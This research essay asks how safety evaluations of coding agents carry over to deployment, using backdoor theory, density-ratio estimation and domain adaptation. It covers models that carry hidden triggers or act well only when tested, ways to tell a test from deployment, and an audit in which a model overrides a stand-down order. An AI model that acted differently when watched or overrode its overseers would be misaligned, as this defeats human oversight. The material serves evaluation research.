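A simpler version doesn't need cryptography. Suppose the model misbehaves whenever it sees a certain random 128-bit password, and the company's system puts that password into every session. An evaluator with 10,000 queries would find it with probability below 10^−34, however much computing power they had. Cryptography helps hide the trigger from people with more access. Anyone who read a few recorded sessions would notice a repeated password, but pairs made with a pseudorandom function look random and practically never repeat.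 Even a thorough comparison of recorded sessions could miss the difference, although replaying one through the model would expose it.

Srivastava also considers evaluators who use a probe to read the model's internals. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both triggers and ordinary inputs, his formula requires about 1.5 million samples from each distribution to estimate the deployment loss to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. That number looks too low for rare triggers, because the proof treats the average loss on flagged tests as if it were computed from all 1.5 million test samples. At p_test = 0.00001, those samples contain about 15 real triggers, far too few to measure how harmful the triggered behaviour is, and the probe also flags about 150,000 ordinary inputs by mistake.

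All of these are worst-case constructions, and Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. He leaves open how well an evaluator could estimate risk from a sequence of distributions, which is what a chain provides. Tests on an intermediate distribution would help if the trigger appeared there. If it appeared in about one in 1,000 inputs, 10,000 tests would contain about ten triggers. But tests on the intermediate distributions would all miss a trigger that first appears in real use, at the end of the chain.

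### Backdoors that nobody can find

A developer can inspect its own model's weights as well as query it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows that even full access to the weights may not be enough to detect a backdoor, which is a change that makes a model behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger and much as before on all others. In the paper's construction, someone with a secret key can slightly alter any input to change the model's behavior on it. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to tell the backdoored model from an ordinary one, even for a defender who can inspect every weight.

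*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), connects backdoors to models that behave well in training so that they can misbehave later. In the analogy, the honest model is the original, the deceptive model is the backdoored one, and the trigger is whatever convinces the deceptive model that training is over. The main difference is that nobody plants this backdoor on purpose, so the analogy treats the training process as the attacker. ARC admits that this is awkward, because an attacker with no restrictions always wins, and any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

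It may be easier to recognise a trigger when it arrives than to find the backdoor in advance. ARC studies this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function, f.
2. A random draw fixes one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function that agrees with f on nearly all inputs but differs on the trigger.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and has to say which.

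With unlimited computing power, the defender wins with high confidence if and only if the two functions disagree on a small enough fraction of inputs. For a neural network, that fraction must be much smaller than roughly one divided by the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the given function's behaviour and flags the input in question if their majority vote on it differs from the given function's output. The small samples rarely include an input on which the two functions differ, so the new models mostly learn f.

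The result reverses if the defender has to run in polynomial time. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, the attacker can then build a pair of functions that differ only on the trigger, and the defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. The limit on computing power weakens the defender, who is in the position of a safety evaluator, whereas in an ordinary hybrid argument such a limit weakens the adversary.

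ARC doubts that the defender's winning strategy would work against a deceptive model. The strategy succeeds because the trigger is random, while a deceptive model would choose its trigger by reasoning about where it is. New models trained from scratch might also turn out to be deceptive, for the same reasons the first one did.

### Training is not a cryptographer with a key

These constructions all depend on someone who generates a key, hides it and uses it to make triggers, and ordinary training has no such person. ARC considers it rather unlikely that training would produce anything as precise as its construction. Training usually improves a model in small steps that each have to raise its score, but a model that gets 127 bits of a 128-bit key right scores no better on the key check than one that gets none right. Training also doesn't reward the model for responding to triggers unless they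 appear in the training data, and in most deployments nobody would add cryptographic triggers to users' sessions.

This is a good reason not to read the theorems as forecasts. It is less reassuring about the general problem. ARC points out that people still can't read most of what goes on inside trained networks, so a model could be obscure enough in practice without a cryptographic trigger or any formal guarantee. An agent that runs code also doesn't need cryptography in its weights, because it can check a signature with standard software, as in the example of next year's code change.

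Developers have an advantage over the defender in these proofs because they can watch the whole training process. ARC compares this to having the attacker's secret key, which makes the backdoored function easy to recognise. For example, if a model learned the company's session key from a leaked configuration file, that file would be in the training data, and a search might find it. Nobody has shown that training records would reveal a subtler trigger, such as a combination of many small clues.

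### Which hardness assumptions still stand

Several of these results depend on problems being hard, and AI systems changed the evidence about hard problems considerably in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify 'Master Problem' Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains that secure cryptography is impossible without one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and that nobody has proved any function to be one-way. One-way functions can exist only if P ≠ NP, which is still unproven. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that they exist, because cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical inputs, not just the worst ones. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. This is progress towards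 showing that hard problems exist, but it doesn't supply a one-way function.

The most dramatic refutation was of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form can be true, needs exponential time in the worst case. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published a faster algorithm. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the running time is subexponential but not polynomial, so P versus NP is unaffected. The refutation does remove the basis for a large body of work that used the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. One computer scientist said that around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

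The refutation does affect one part of cryptography. A cryptanalyst can turn the task of reversing a function into a 3-SAT problem whose size is proportional to the number of logic gates that compute the function. If the number of gates grows only in proportion to the input length, the new algorithm reverses the function in subexponential time. The result yields no useful attack on practical ciphers, which need many more gates than they have key bits. Cryptographers also don't generally need exponential hardness, because the usual definition of security allows subexponential attacks. One such attack on RSA has been known for decades, which is why RSA keys have 2,048 bits or more while 128 bits are enough for other ciphers.

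In early September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, with the help of AI coding agents. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the cost at about $414,000 and stresses that the method was a known algorithm running on better software. The previous record in the series, RSA-250, had stood since 2020. Lu estimates that sieving, the stage that used most of the computing time, cost about a tenth as much as in earlier public work. The record doesn't threaten 2,048-bit keys, because the cost of factoring rises steeply with the length of the number.

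A Google system also improved the best proven limit on how long factoring takes, which had stood since 1992. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), the new limit has the same general form that mathematicians already expected of the best practical method. Cryptographers had already assumed that speed, so the assumption behind Goldwasser and Micali's encryption, which would fail if factoring were easy, still stands for long enough keys.

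ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the newest encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers, use lattices with extra structure that makes them more efficient. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that weakens this approach in theory by solving some structured lattice problems in a running time not far above polynomial. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the attack would need a computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. In a statement included in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a review group of cryptographers said that Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The result undermines the belief that longer keys would make structured lattices safer against quantum computers at the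 expected rate. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reported that the group expects improvements to the attack soon.

Elliptic curves are harder to judge. Most people now use them for the groups in Diffie–Hellman assumptions like the one in the ElGamal proof. On December 2, the US National Security Agency warned of weaknesses in present-day encryption that AI companies had disclosed privately. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* cites an official who said the warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's lattice result. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes a joint government statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Google and Mozilla have since begun to abandon the widely used curve P-256, though CNA's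 *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* quotes a cryptographer who sees no sign of a practical break. The discovery has not been published, so it is unclear which assumption it weakens.

Ciphers with a shared secret key have held up better. In July, Anthropic described an attack that Claude found on a reduced version of AES, the most common such cipher, but the attack does not break the full version.

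Srivastava's passive and adaptive bounds, the password example, and a chain from the sandbox to the company's repositories don't depend on any problem being computationally hard, so they would be unaffected even if all of modern cryptography were broken. The trapdoor theorem and the undetectable backdoors would lose their support if one-way functions did not exist, which would help evaluators, but nothing published in 2026 shows that one-way functions don't exist.

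The recent results show that an untested claim of hardness deserves little weight. Experts had studied the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years without refuting it before an AI system did. A claim that no model of a given size can recognise a new sandbox has no such history, and the people who tested it may be less capable than the models it covers. The cryptographers' review group has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood the attempts and how much effort they put in. Evaluators could keep a similar record for each link, listing the distinguishers that failed, the data each was given and the date of the attempt. They could repeat the attempt whenever a stronger model becomes available.

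## Experiments with intermediate distributions in machine learning

Outside safety testing, machine-learning researchers have built chains of intermediate distributions to adapt classifiers to data unlike their training data and to measure how far apart two distributions are. Both lines of work offer evidence on how many intermediate distributions to use and where to put them. In both, errors accumulated along the chain, as they would in a safety evaluation.

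### Self-training through intermediate domains

Gradual domain adaptation moves a classifier step by step from a labeled distribution to a distant unlabeled one. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) had a neural network classify photographs of American high-school seniors by gender, with labels only for the oldest 2,000, from 1905 to 1935. After training on these, the network correctly classified about 98% of other photographs from the same years, but only 75% of those from 1969 to 1973.

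Self-training is meant to close this gap without new labels. The old classifier predicts labels for the new photographs, and a new classifier trains on these predictions, known as pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. Applying this directly to the latest photographs raised accuracy only to 77%, because too many of the predictions were wrong. Kumar and colleagues reached 84% by working through 14,000 unlabelled photographs from the years in between and retraining at each stage.

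They ran the same comparison on handwritten digits and on artificial clusters of points that drift over time. The digits were nearly upright at the start of the chain and rotated by 55 to 60 degrees at the end. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of each chain.

| Method | Drifting clusters | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
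| Self-training on the far end only | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Self-training step by step | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The last two rows use the same intermediate data, so the large difference between them, especially for the digits, comes from the order in which the classifier is trained on it. Regularisation, which stops the classifier from fitting its training data too closely, also matters. The old classifier already fits its own guesses perfectly, so without regularisation, training on them does little to make the new classifier different. In a repeat of the digits experiment, turning regularisation off cut accuracy from 84% to 46%.

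All of these gains come from changing the classifier. The unadapted classifier gets 75.3% of the later portraits right regardless of the number of intermediate distributions. A safety evaluation tests a fixed model, so it can't benefit from a chain in this way.

Small steps are also not enough by themselves. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues replaced the intermediate rotations with mixtures of the two end distributions, in which 5% of the images came from the far end, then 10%, and so on. Neighbouring distributions were at most 0.05 apart in total variation distance, yet step-by-step self-training got only 33.5% of the digits right, about the same as self-training directly on the far end. Self-training needs each image to change only slightly between steps, and this chain has no images at the halfway rotation of 30 degrees.

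### How fast errors can grow

Kumar and colleagues also prove a guarantee for linear classifiers. It assumes that some classifier separates the classes at every step with a margin γ, a clear distance between the boundary and nearly all of the points. If no point moves further than s between neighbouring distributions, and s is less than γ, each round of self-training multiplies the loss by at most 2/(1 − s/γ), apart from smaller terms. After k steps, with n unlabelled examples at each,

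error at the end ≤ e^(ck) · (error at the start + O(1/√n)),

where c is a constant. The factor is never below 2. If s is half the margin, it is 4, and a starting loss of 0.1% leaves no useful guarantee after five steps.

The factor of 2 comes from counting the wrong labels twice. The old classifier's pseudo-labels are wrong on some fraction b of the new examples. The best available classifier is right about nearly all the examples, so it disagrees with the pseudo-labels on a fraction of about b. The new classifier fits the pseudo-labels at least as well, so it disagrees with them on at most about b. It can therefore be wrong on a fraction b where it copied a wrong label, and on about another b where it departed from a right one.

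An example shows that the error can grow exponentially. All the points lie on a line, and the classifier labels everything to the right of 0 positive. Half the examples are negative and stay at −10. Almost all the positive ones start at 1, but some, making up 1% of all examples, are at −0.1, where the classifier gets them wrong. Over the next two steps, another 0.5% of the examples move from 1 to 0.5 and then to −0.1. The share that moves then doubles every two steps, so after 12 steps the error has grown from 1% to 32.5%. A cutoff at −5 would have classified every example correctly throughout, but self-training doesn't find it, because the pseudo-labels always match the cutoff at 0.

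The error in this example grows because the number of points that cross the cutoff keeps doubling. Retraining is not the cause, since the classifier does not change during those 12 steps. The guarantee depends only on how far the furthest-moving point travels, which is never more than 0.6 here, and not on how many points move. Total variation distance does depend on how many points move. The distances on the 12 links add up to 0.63, which is larger than the 0.315 rise in the error.

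### A frozen model and a retrained judge

When a model is frozen and the evaluator bounds each link in total variation distance, the harm rate can change by at most ε_i on link i, whatever it was before. An error on one link does not multiply the error on the next, so the total error does not grow exponentially. For example, nine links with a bound of 0.002 each could raise a harm rate of 0.1% to at most 1.9%.

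The judge also needs to stay fixed along the chain. Suppose an evaluator has expert verdicts only for sandbox sessions, and adapts an automatic grader to the company's sessions by self-training it at each intermediate distribution. As with any change of judge, the harm rates no longer cancel along the chain, and each grader's mistakes enter the next grader's training data. Even if the error grows by the smallest possible factor, 2 per round, an error rate of 0.1% in the first grader could reach 51% after nine rounds without violating Kumar and colleagues' guarantee.

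This worst case requires the distribution to shift. If it stays the same, they prove that the loss grows by at most its starting value in each round, so 0.1% could become at most 1% after nine rounds. But a frozen grader's loss would not grow at all. A retrained grader is also risky because its mistakes can look like improvements in safety. If it gradually stopped recognising one kind of harmful command, the measured harm rate would fall along the chain. Having experts check a sample of verdicts at each intermediate distribution would expose this, if they can judge those sessions.

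Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, show that errors can add up rather than multiply even with retraining. They first show that a fixed classifier's loss changes at each step by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the consecutive distributions. In its simplest form, this is the least average distance that points have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Because it is an average, it depends on how many points move, unlike the measure in the exponential guarantee.

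The constant depends on how sharply the classifier's score and the loss can change between nearby points. A yes-or-no mark such as J's changes abruptly, and the right action for a coding agent can too. The additive result therefore does not give a useful bound for the self-trained grader.

### How many steps, and where to put them

For gradual self-training, Wang and colleagues bound the error at the far end by the error at the start plus terms of the order of

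kΔ + k/√n + 1/√(nk),

where k is the number of steps, Δ is the average Wasserstein distance between neighbours and n is the number of unlabelled examples per distribution. The first term is the length of the whole path. The second is the sampling error from each round of retraining, which accumulates. The third shrinks as k rises, because the classifier sees more data in total. (The bound hides constants and logarithmic factors.)

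Wang and colleagues conclude that there is a best number of steps. The formula gives only weak support for this. If the path length is fixed and every hidden factor is 1, the sum is smallest when k, the number of steps, is below 1, which means using as few steps as possible. If the hidden factor on the last term is 100, the best k is about 14. The experiments are more convincing, because on each of four datasets the error at the far end, averaged over 20 runs, fell as they added steps and then rose again.

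A safety chain also requires more samples. If an evaluator measures one classifier's advantage on each of five links, the margins of error add up. Keeping their total to 0.001 takes about 48 million samples from each distribution, compared with 1.9 million for a single link. Extra links are worthwhile only if they make the comparison easier in some other way.

*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the path is at least as long as the Wasserstein distance between its ends, and exactly that long only if the intermediates lie in order along a shortest path. It recommends spacing them evenly along that shortest path. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) likewise finds that the path gets longer when the intermediates stray from the optimal route. The triangle inequality places the same limit on a sum of total variation distances, but the best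 path depends on the distance used. The mixture chain, for example, is a shortest path in total variation distance but was useless for adapting the classifier.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested how spacing affects accuracy, using digits rotated from 0 to 60 degrees and a single intermediate distribution. Accuracy was highest and most stable with the intermediate near 30 degrees, and lowest with no intermediate. Their full method, which learns a continuous path for the network's internal representations, reached 97.0% on rotated digits and 87.6% on the portraits, compared with 90.6% and 84.8% for the best earlier gradual methods in their comparison. It still needs intermediates in a known order, without abrupt changes in meaning.

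Real intermediates are often scarce, and He and colleagues try to generate the missing ones as follows:

1. Convert the images at both ends into features, using the first two layers of the network.
2. Match the examples at the two ends so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible.
3. Place new points at regular intervals along the straight line between each pair of partners.
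4. Self-train through the resulting distributions in order.

Generating intermediate distributions worked very well for images whose pixel values shift from one range to another. With no real intermediates, four generated ones raised accuracy from 40.5% to 79.1%. Generation alone failed for digits rotated by 45 degrees, where accuracy was 50.3% without any intermediates and between 47% and 49% with one to four generated ones. Four real intermediates raised accuracy to 75.5%, and generating three more in each gap raised it to 86.4%.

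He et al. suggest that a straight line between two images approximates a rotation poorly, even in the network's feature space. Blending an upright digit with a tilted one may not produce a digit tilted at half the angle. Generated intermediates are therefore most useful for filling small gaps between real ones. An evaluator who asked a language model to write sessions "halfway" between a sandbox and a company's repositories could have the same problem, because the sessions might resemble neither.

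### Measuring a gap that is too wide for one classifier

The density ratio p(x)/q(x) is how many times as likely a sample x is under p as under q. An evaluator who knew this ratio for every session could compute the total variation distance and the KL divergence, and reweight sandbox results to estimate the harm rate in deployment. The usual way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier on equal numbers of samples from p and q. If the classifier gives an 80% probability that x came from p, the estimated ratio is 80/20, or 4.

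Estimating the ratio of two densities, p and q, by training a classifier to tell their samples apart fails when the distributions are too easy to separate. Suppose that the true ratio is a billion at nearly every sample from p. A classifier that estimates it as a million already labels almost all of those samples correctly, and correcting the estimate would reduce its average loss on them by only about one millionth. Training therefore does little to correct the ratio. The most informative samples lie where p and q overlap, and a dataset of ordinary size may not contain any.

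Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020). In their experiments, it appears when the KL divergence between the two distributions exceeds about 20 nats. At 20 nats, the typical density ratio is e^20, or nearly 500 million. Collecting more data helps little because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence.

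Their solution is to place intermediate distributions between the two ends and multiply the ratios along the chain:

p_0(x)/p_k(x) = [p_0(x)/p_1(x)] · [p_1(x)/p_2(x)] · … · [p_{k−1}(x)/p_k(x)].

When the density ratios between neighbouring distributions are multiplied, the intermediate densities cancel, and taking logarithms turns the product into a telescoping sum. A classifier makes many mistakes on each neighbouring pair, so it needs accurate confidence to achieve a low loss. In a test on a very narrow Gaussian and a broad one, the chain of classifiers estimated the density ratio better from 100 samples than a single classifier did from 100,000.

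Intermediate distributions make a large gap easier to measure but do not reduce it, as the ten-step Gaussian chain from earlier shows. The KL divergences between neighboring distributions added up to only 0.45, although the divergence between the ends was 4.5, because each one used samples from its own link. Telescoping evaluates every ratio on the same samples, here from D_0. On these samples, the log-ratio averages 0.045 for the first link and 0.855 for the last, and the averages for all ten links add up to exactly 4.5.

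### Two ways of making the intermediates

Rhodes and colleagues make intermediate samples by pairing a random sample x_0 from one end with a random sample x_k from the other. For continuous data such as pixel values, they take a weighted combination,

√(1 − α²)·x_0 + α·x_k,

and increase α from 0 to 1 along the chain. With α = 0.6, for example, the sample is 0.8·x_0 + 0.6·x_k. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so the variance stays constant if both ends have the same variance, and a classifier can't use a change in variance to tell neighbours apart.

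For discrete data, intermediate samples can be built by replacing the coordinates of x_0 with those of x_k in blocks. The first intermediate takes its first block from x_k and the rest from x_0, the next takes two blocks from x_k, and so on. This is the same construction as the cryptographic chain in which truly random blocks replace the outputs of a generator one at a time. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) uses a similar scheme to estimate the unknown parameters of a statistical model one parameter or block at a time.

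The parts of a coding session depend heavily on one another, unlike the generator's blocks in cryptography, which are independent and can be replaced without conflicting with the others. If the first half of a session came from the sandbox and the second from the company, the agent might open a file that did not exist a moment earlier, and a classifier could easily detect where the halves were joined.

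Rhodes and colleagues tested the block method on a task without this difficulty. The task uses pairs of grids of handwritten characters, in which each character in the second grid follows, in its alphabet, the character at the same position in the first. Swapping one position therefore breaks only one of these relationships. The chain accurately estimated the information shared by the two grids, up to about 35 nats, while methods that estimate a single ratio could not. On 320-dimensional Gaussians, a chain built from weighted combinations was accurate up to 80 nats, whereas a single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20.

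The method of making the intermediate distributions mattered more than their number. In a model of handwritten digits, changing the number from 5 to 30 altered the score by at most 0.03 bits per pixel. Combining raw pixels, rather than a transformed version of the images that already captured some of their structure, worsened the score by about 0.1. He and colleagues also got much better results from features than from raw pixels.

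### When the chain underestimates the gap

All three inventors of the telescoping method later co-wrote a critique of it, *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023). They point out that each classifier trains on its own pair of neighbouring distributions but then has to estimate ratios for samples from the two ends of the chain. In the ten-step Gaussian chain, the last classifier would train on scores around 3 and then have to estimate ratios for scores around 0, though its training data may include none that low.

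Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch in 2020 but did not find it to be a problem in their experiments. It is a problem for pairs of distributions that are further apart. The table shows the true gap in nats and the average estimates from three methods.

| Distributions | True gap | One classifier | Chain | Multinomial method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional Gaussians | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
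| The same, with means further apart | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 320 dimensions, equal means | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 dimensions, different means | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

The multinomial method trains one classifier to identify which distribution a sample came from, choosing among the two end distributions and the auxiliary ones. Because the classifier sees data from the whole range, it does not have to extrapolate from one pair of neighbours. The auxiliary distributions need not form a chain. For the one-dimensional Gaussians, Srivastava and colleagues used a single broad distribution that overlaps both ends, while the telescoping chain used up to 28 intermediates. But the multinomial method has no error bound, and its results depend on the choice of auxiliary distributions. In one 40-dimensional test, it gave an estimate of 120 nats when the true value was 100.

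The chain's estimate is too low in every row, which is the dangerous direction for an evaluator because a safety argument that used it would understate the change in the harm rate. Even small errors on each link can matter. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) notes in its survey of such methods that every intermediate ratio contributes its own estimation error. If each of 28 links is off by 0.1 nats in the same direction, the total is off by 2.8 nats, and the estimated ratio is wrong by a factor of about 16.

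Safety evaluators would also usually need to measure much smaller gaps. Two Gaussians with the same variance and a divergence of 20 nats have a total variation distance of about 0.998, so an additive bound on the harm rate is worthless well before the density chasm becomes a problem for a single classifier. When the gap is small enough for the bound to be useful, the two distributions are very hard to tell apart, and the main problem is sampling error. Telescoping would be more useful for reweighting test results or for the ratio bounds that rare harms require, because both depend on the size of the ratio.

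Newer methods replace the separate steps with a continuous path, so the log-ratio becomes an integral instead of a sum. The path still has to be chosen well, and *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing it. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) reports that its method is more accurate than an earlier continuous method on Gaussians whose means are 4 apart in every dimension, and takes about a third of the computing time per training step.

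A continuous path does not help if the two ends barely overlap. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) calls this a support chasm and adds random noise along the path so the intermediate distributions cover more of the space between the ends. Noise can blur a pixel value, but it is very unlikely to produce a valid signature on next year's code change, so a clue like that signature would still make the density ratio infinite on some link of the chain.

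## Building intermediate distributions between a safety test and deployment

An evaluator can build a chain for the coding agent by starting from the sandbox and replacing one component of a session at a time with the company's version. The main components are the task text, system prompt, files, tool responses, user's replies, length of the history and agent's permissions. The table lists them in a workable order. The task text and files change together because a company ticket wouldn't make sense with the sandbox's files.

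| Distribution | What changes | Who can sample from it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_1: system prompt | The company's coding tool supplies the prompt and tool definitions | The developer | Setting up the tool once |
| D_2: task text and files | Old tickets, with the code as it stood when each was opened, replace invented tasks in a toy project | The company, or a developer with its permission | Rebuilding old environments and removing secrets |
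| D_3: tool responses | Replies modelled on recorded ones replace fixed replies from outside services | The same | Integration work and a second model |
| D_4: users | Engineers replace a model that plays the user | The company | Engineers' time |
| D_5: history | Sessions with hundreds of steps replace short ones | The company | Computing time and more of the engineers' time |
| D_6: permissions | Live credentials replace fake ones | Nobody, without risking real damage | Whatever damage the agent does |

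For some of these links, the two distributions are very easy to tell apart. The company's system prompt is a fixed text, so a distinguisher that looks for it has an advantage of 1 between D_0 and D_1. Counting steps separates D_4 from D_5 almost as well. A bound on either link would be useless, but the evaluator doesn't need one. The developer can test the agent directly on D_1 and, with the company's help, on everything up to D_5. Changing the components separately is still worthwhile because it shows which of them reveal that the agent is being tested.

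If the company won't share its code, the developer can test only up to D_1. The step from D_1 to the next distribution then needs a bound, but no useful bound exists because the company's code is easy to tell from a toy project, so the company should run the tests itself.

### What the replacements achieve

Most of the published evidence comes from Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. In Petri, an auditor model writes the system prompt, plays the user and makes up the tool responses for the target model being tested.

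Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. They ran 50 audits on debugging tasks that included a test that was impossible to pass and that the user asked the target not to change. A judge model then compared each audit with a real session from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and chose the one that looked more real. The judge chose the audit in 4.6% of comparisons when the materials were invented and in 32.8% when they were real. Guessing would give 50%.

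These win rates give a lower bound on the distance between audits and real sessions. If two distributions have total variation distance d, even the best judge picks correctly from a random pair at most 1 − (1 − d)²/2 of the time. A judge that is right 95.4% of the time implies a distance of at least 0.70, and one that is right 67.2% of the time implies at least 0.19. The real materials helped a great deal, but a distance of 0.19 would still allow the agent's harm rate to rise from 0.1% to about 19%. The bound is only approximate, because the 25 real sessions all came from one researcher's own work, and the judge may have picked up on that researcher's habits or on the lower stakes of the tasks.

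Meridian Labs' *Dish* runs the target inside the real Claude Code or a similar product, so the system prompt and tool definitions can match deployment exactly, and the auditor talks to the target as a user would. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that on coding scenarios this setup raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with each target acting as its own judge. For four other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the win rate reached only 2% or 3%.

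Simulated users are harder to improve. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real users' messages as examples for a set of chat audits, but this had little effect. Ahlqvist and colleagues had more success using extra computing time on each of the auditor's moves. The auditor drafts a message or tool response, a copy of the target critiques whatever looks artificial, the auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the target picks the more realistic version. With four drafts per move and two rounds of revision each, the win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The cost of an audit of Sonnet 4.6 rose from $0.93 to an estimated $19.

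More realism can also remove the situation that the test was meant to create. In one of these audits, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station. In the standard version, it learned that a falsified report was about to go to the regulator, overrode an order to stand down and sent an alert. In the revised version, no such report was due and nobody ordered it to stand down, so it never had to decide whether to override an order and send an alert. A lower harm rate at the next distribution in a chain may therefore only mean that the model had fewer chances to do harm.

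A partly live system is a practical compromise for tool responses. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents. Tools that only read information may stay live, while tools that change something return synthetic responses in the correct format. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes, though connecting the components took most of the engineering effort. The method does not test delays, lasting changes of state or side effects. Each of these gaps could give the coding agent a clue that it is being tested. A synthetic deletion might return instantly when a real one would take a minute, and the deleted table might still be there afterwards.

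### Order and interaction

Seven components can change in 5,040 orders, each passing through some of the 128 combinations of sandbox and company versions. Each order is a walk along the edges of a hypercube, like the one in Goldwasser and Micali's proof. The additive bound holds for every walk, so the evaluator can choose the one with the smallest sum.

Some walks work very badly because they combine test and deployment components that don't fit together. If the task text changes first, the agent gets an engineer's ticket about a file that the sandbox doesn't contain, and a distinguisher can detect the mismatch almost every time. Pairing real files with an invented user causes a subtler mismatch. Suppose a distinguisher checks whether the user's remarks about the project match the files. They match in 98% of sandbox sessions, where the evaluator wrote both, and in 97% of company sessions.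 With real files and an invented user, they match in only 60%, because the user keeps mentioning modules that the engineers deleted last year. The check then has advantages of 0.38 and 0.37 on the two links, for a total of 0.75, but an advantage of only 0.01 between the ends. Changing the files and the user in one step would avoid this.

Kissane and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect. With real materials, the judge flagged audits as "too clean" much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had to keep track of a more complicated environment. A plan written in advance may help. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports that such plans made audits for code sabotage more realistic and more consistent.

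The effect of one replacement also depends on the others. In a scenario where the target could block its own shutdown, using real materials alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the task raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten task raised it to 19.3%. Someone who tried the materials first might have concluded that they made no difference. Testing parts separately can also miss their combined effect. *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace* describes a passage stating that the model was in an evaluation. None of the passage's three clauses had a statistically significant effect on its own, which is consistent with an effect spread over the whole passage.

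Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the gains from their two improvements, the real coding tool and the revised auditor moves, added up on purpose-built coding scenarios, but not reliably when the auditor tried to re-create 50 real coding tasks. In further tests with Opus 4.7, audits inside the real tool looked more realistic than standard audits in 59.2% of direct comparisons. Yet they beat real sessions slightly less often than standard audits did (13.6% against 15.8%), though this difference is small enough to be noise. Still, an evaluator can't assume that the test that looks more realistic is closer to deployment, and should measure each link directly instead of ranking the intermediates by a realism score.

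### Mixing the two ends

Mixing whole sessions is much easier than replacing components. D_1 draws 1% of its sessions from the company and 99% from the sandbox, D_2 draws 2% from the company, and so on. With 100 links, no distinguisher has an advantage above 0.01 on any link, and no classifier has an AUROC above 0.51, however different the sandbox and company sessions are. An evaluator could therefore truthfully report that each stage is almost indistinguishable from the next.

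The report would say nothing about the agent. Every session in the mixture is a plain sandbox session or a plain company session, so no stage contains a new kind of situation. The harm rate simply moves along a straight line:

h(D_i) = (1 − i/k)·h(D_0) + (i/k)·h(D_k).

The unknown rate h(D_k) appears at every stage after D_0. Even to measure h(D_1), the developer would have to let the agent work in the company's real repositories 1% of the time. Self-training on mixtures of upright and rotated digits failed for a similar reason.

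A staged rollout, in which the company gives the agent 1% of its tasks, then 10%, then all of them, is a mixture chain and can be sensible. But the company learns only by watching the real sessions. If the first stage covers 100 sessions and the deployment harm rate is 2.1%, the company should expect about two harmful actions. The small distance between stages limits how much damage each expansion can add, but it is not evidence that the agent is safe.

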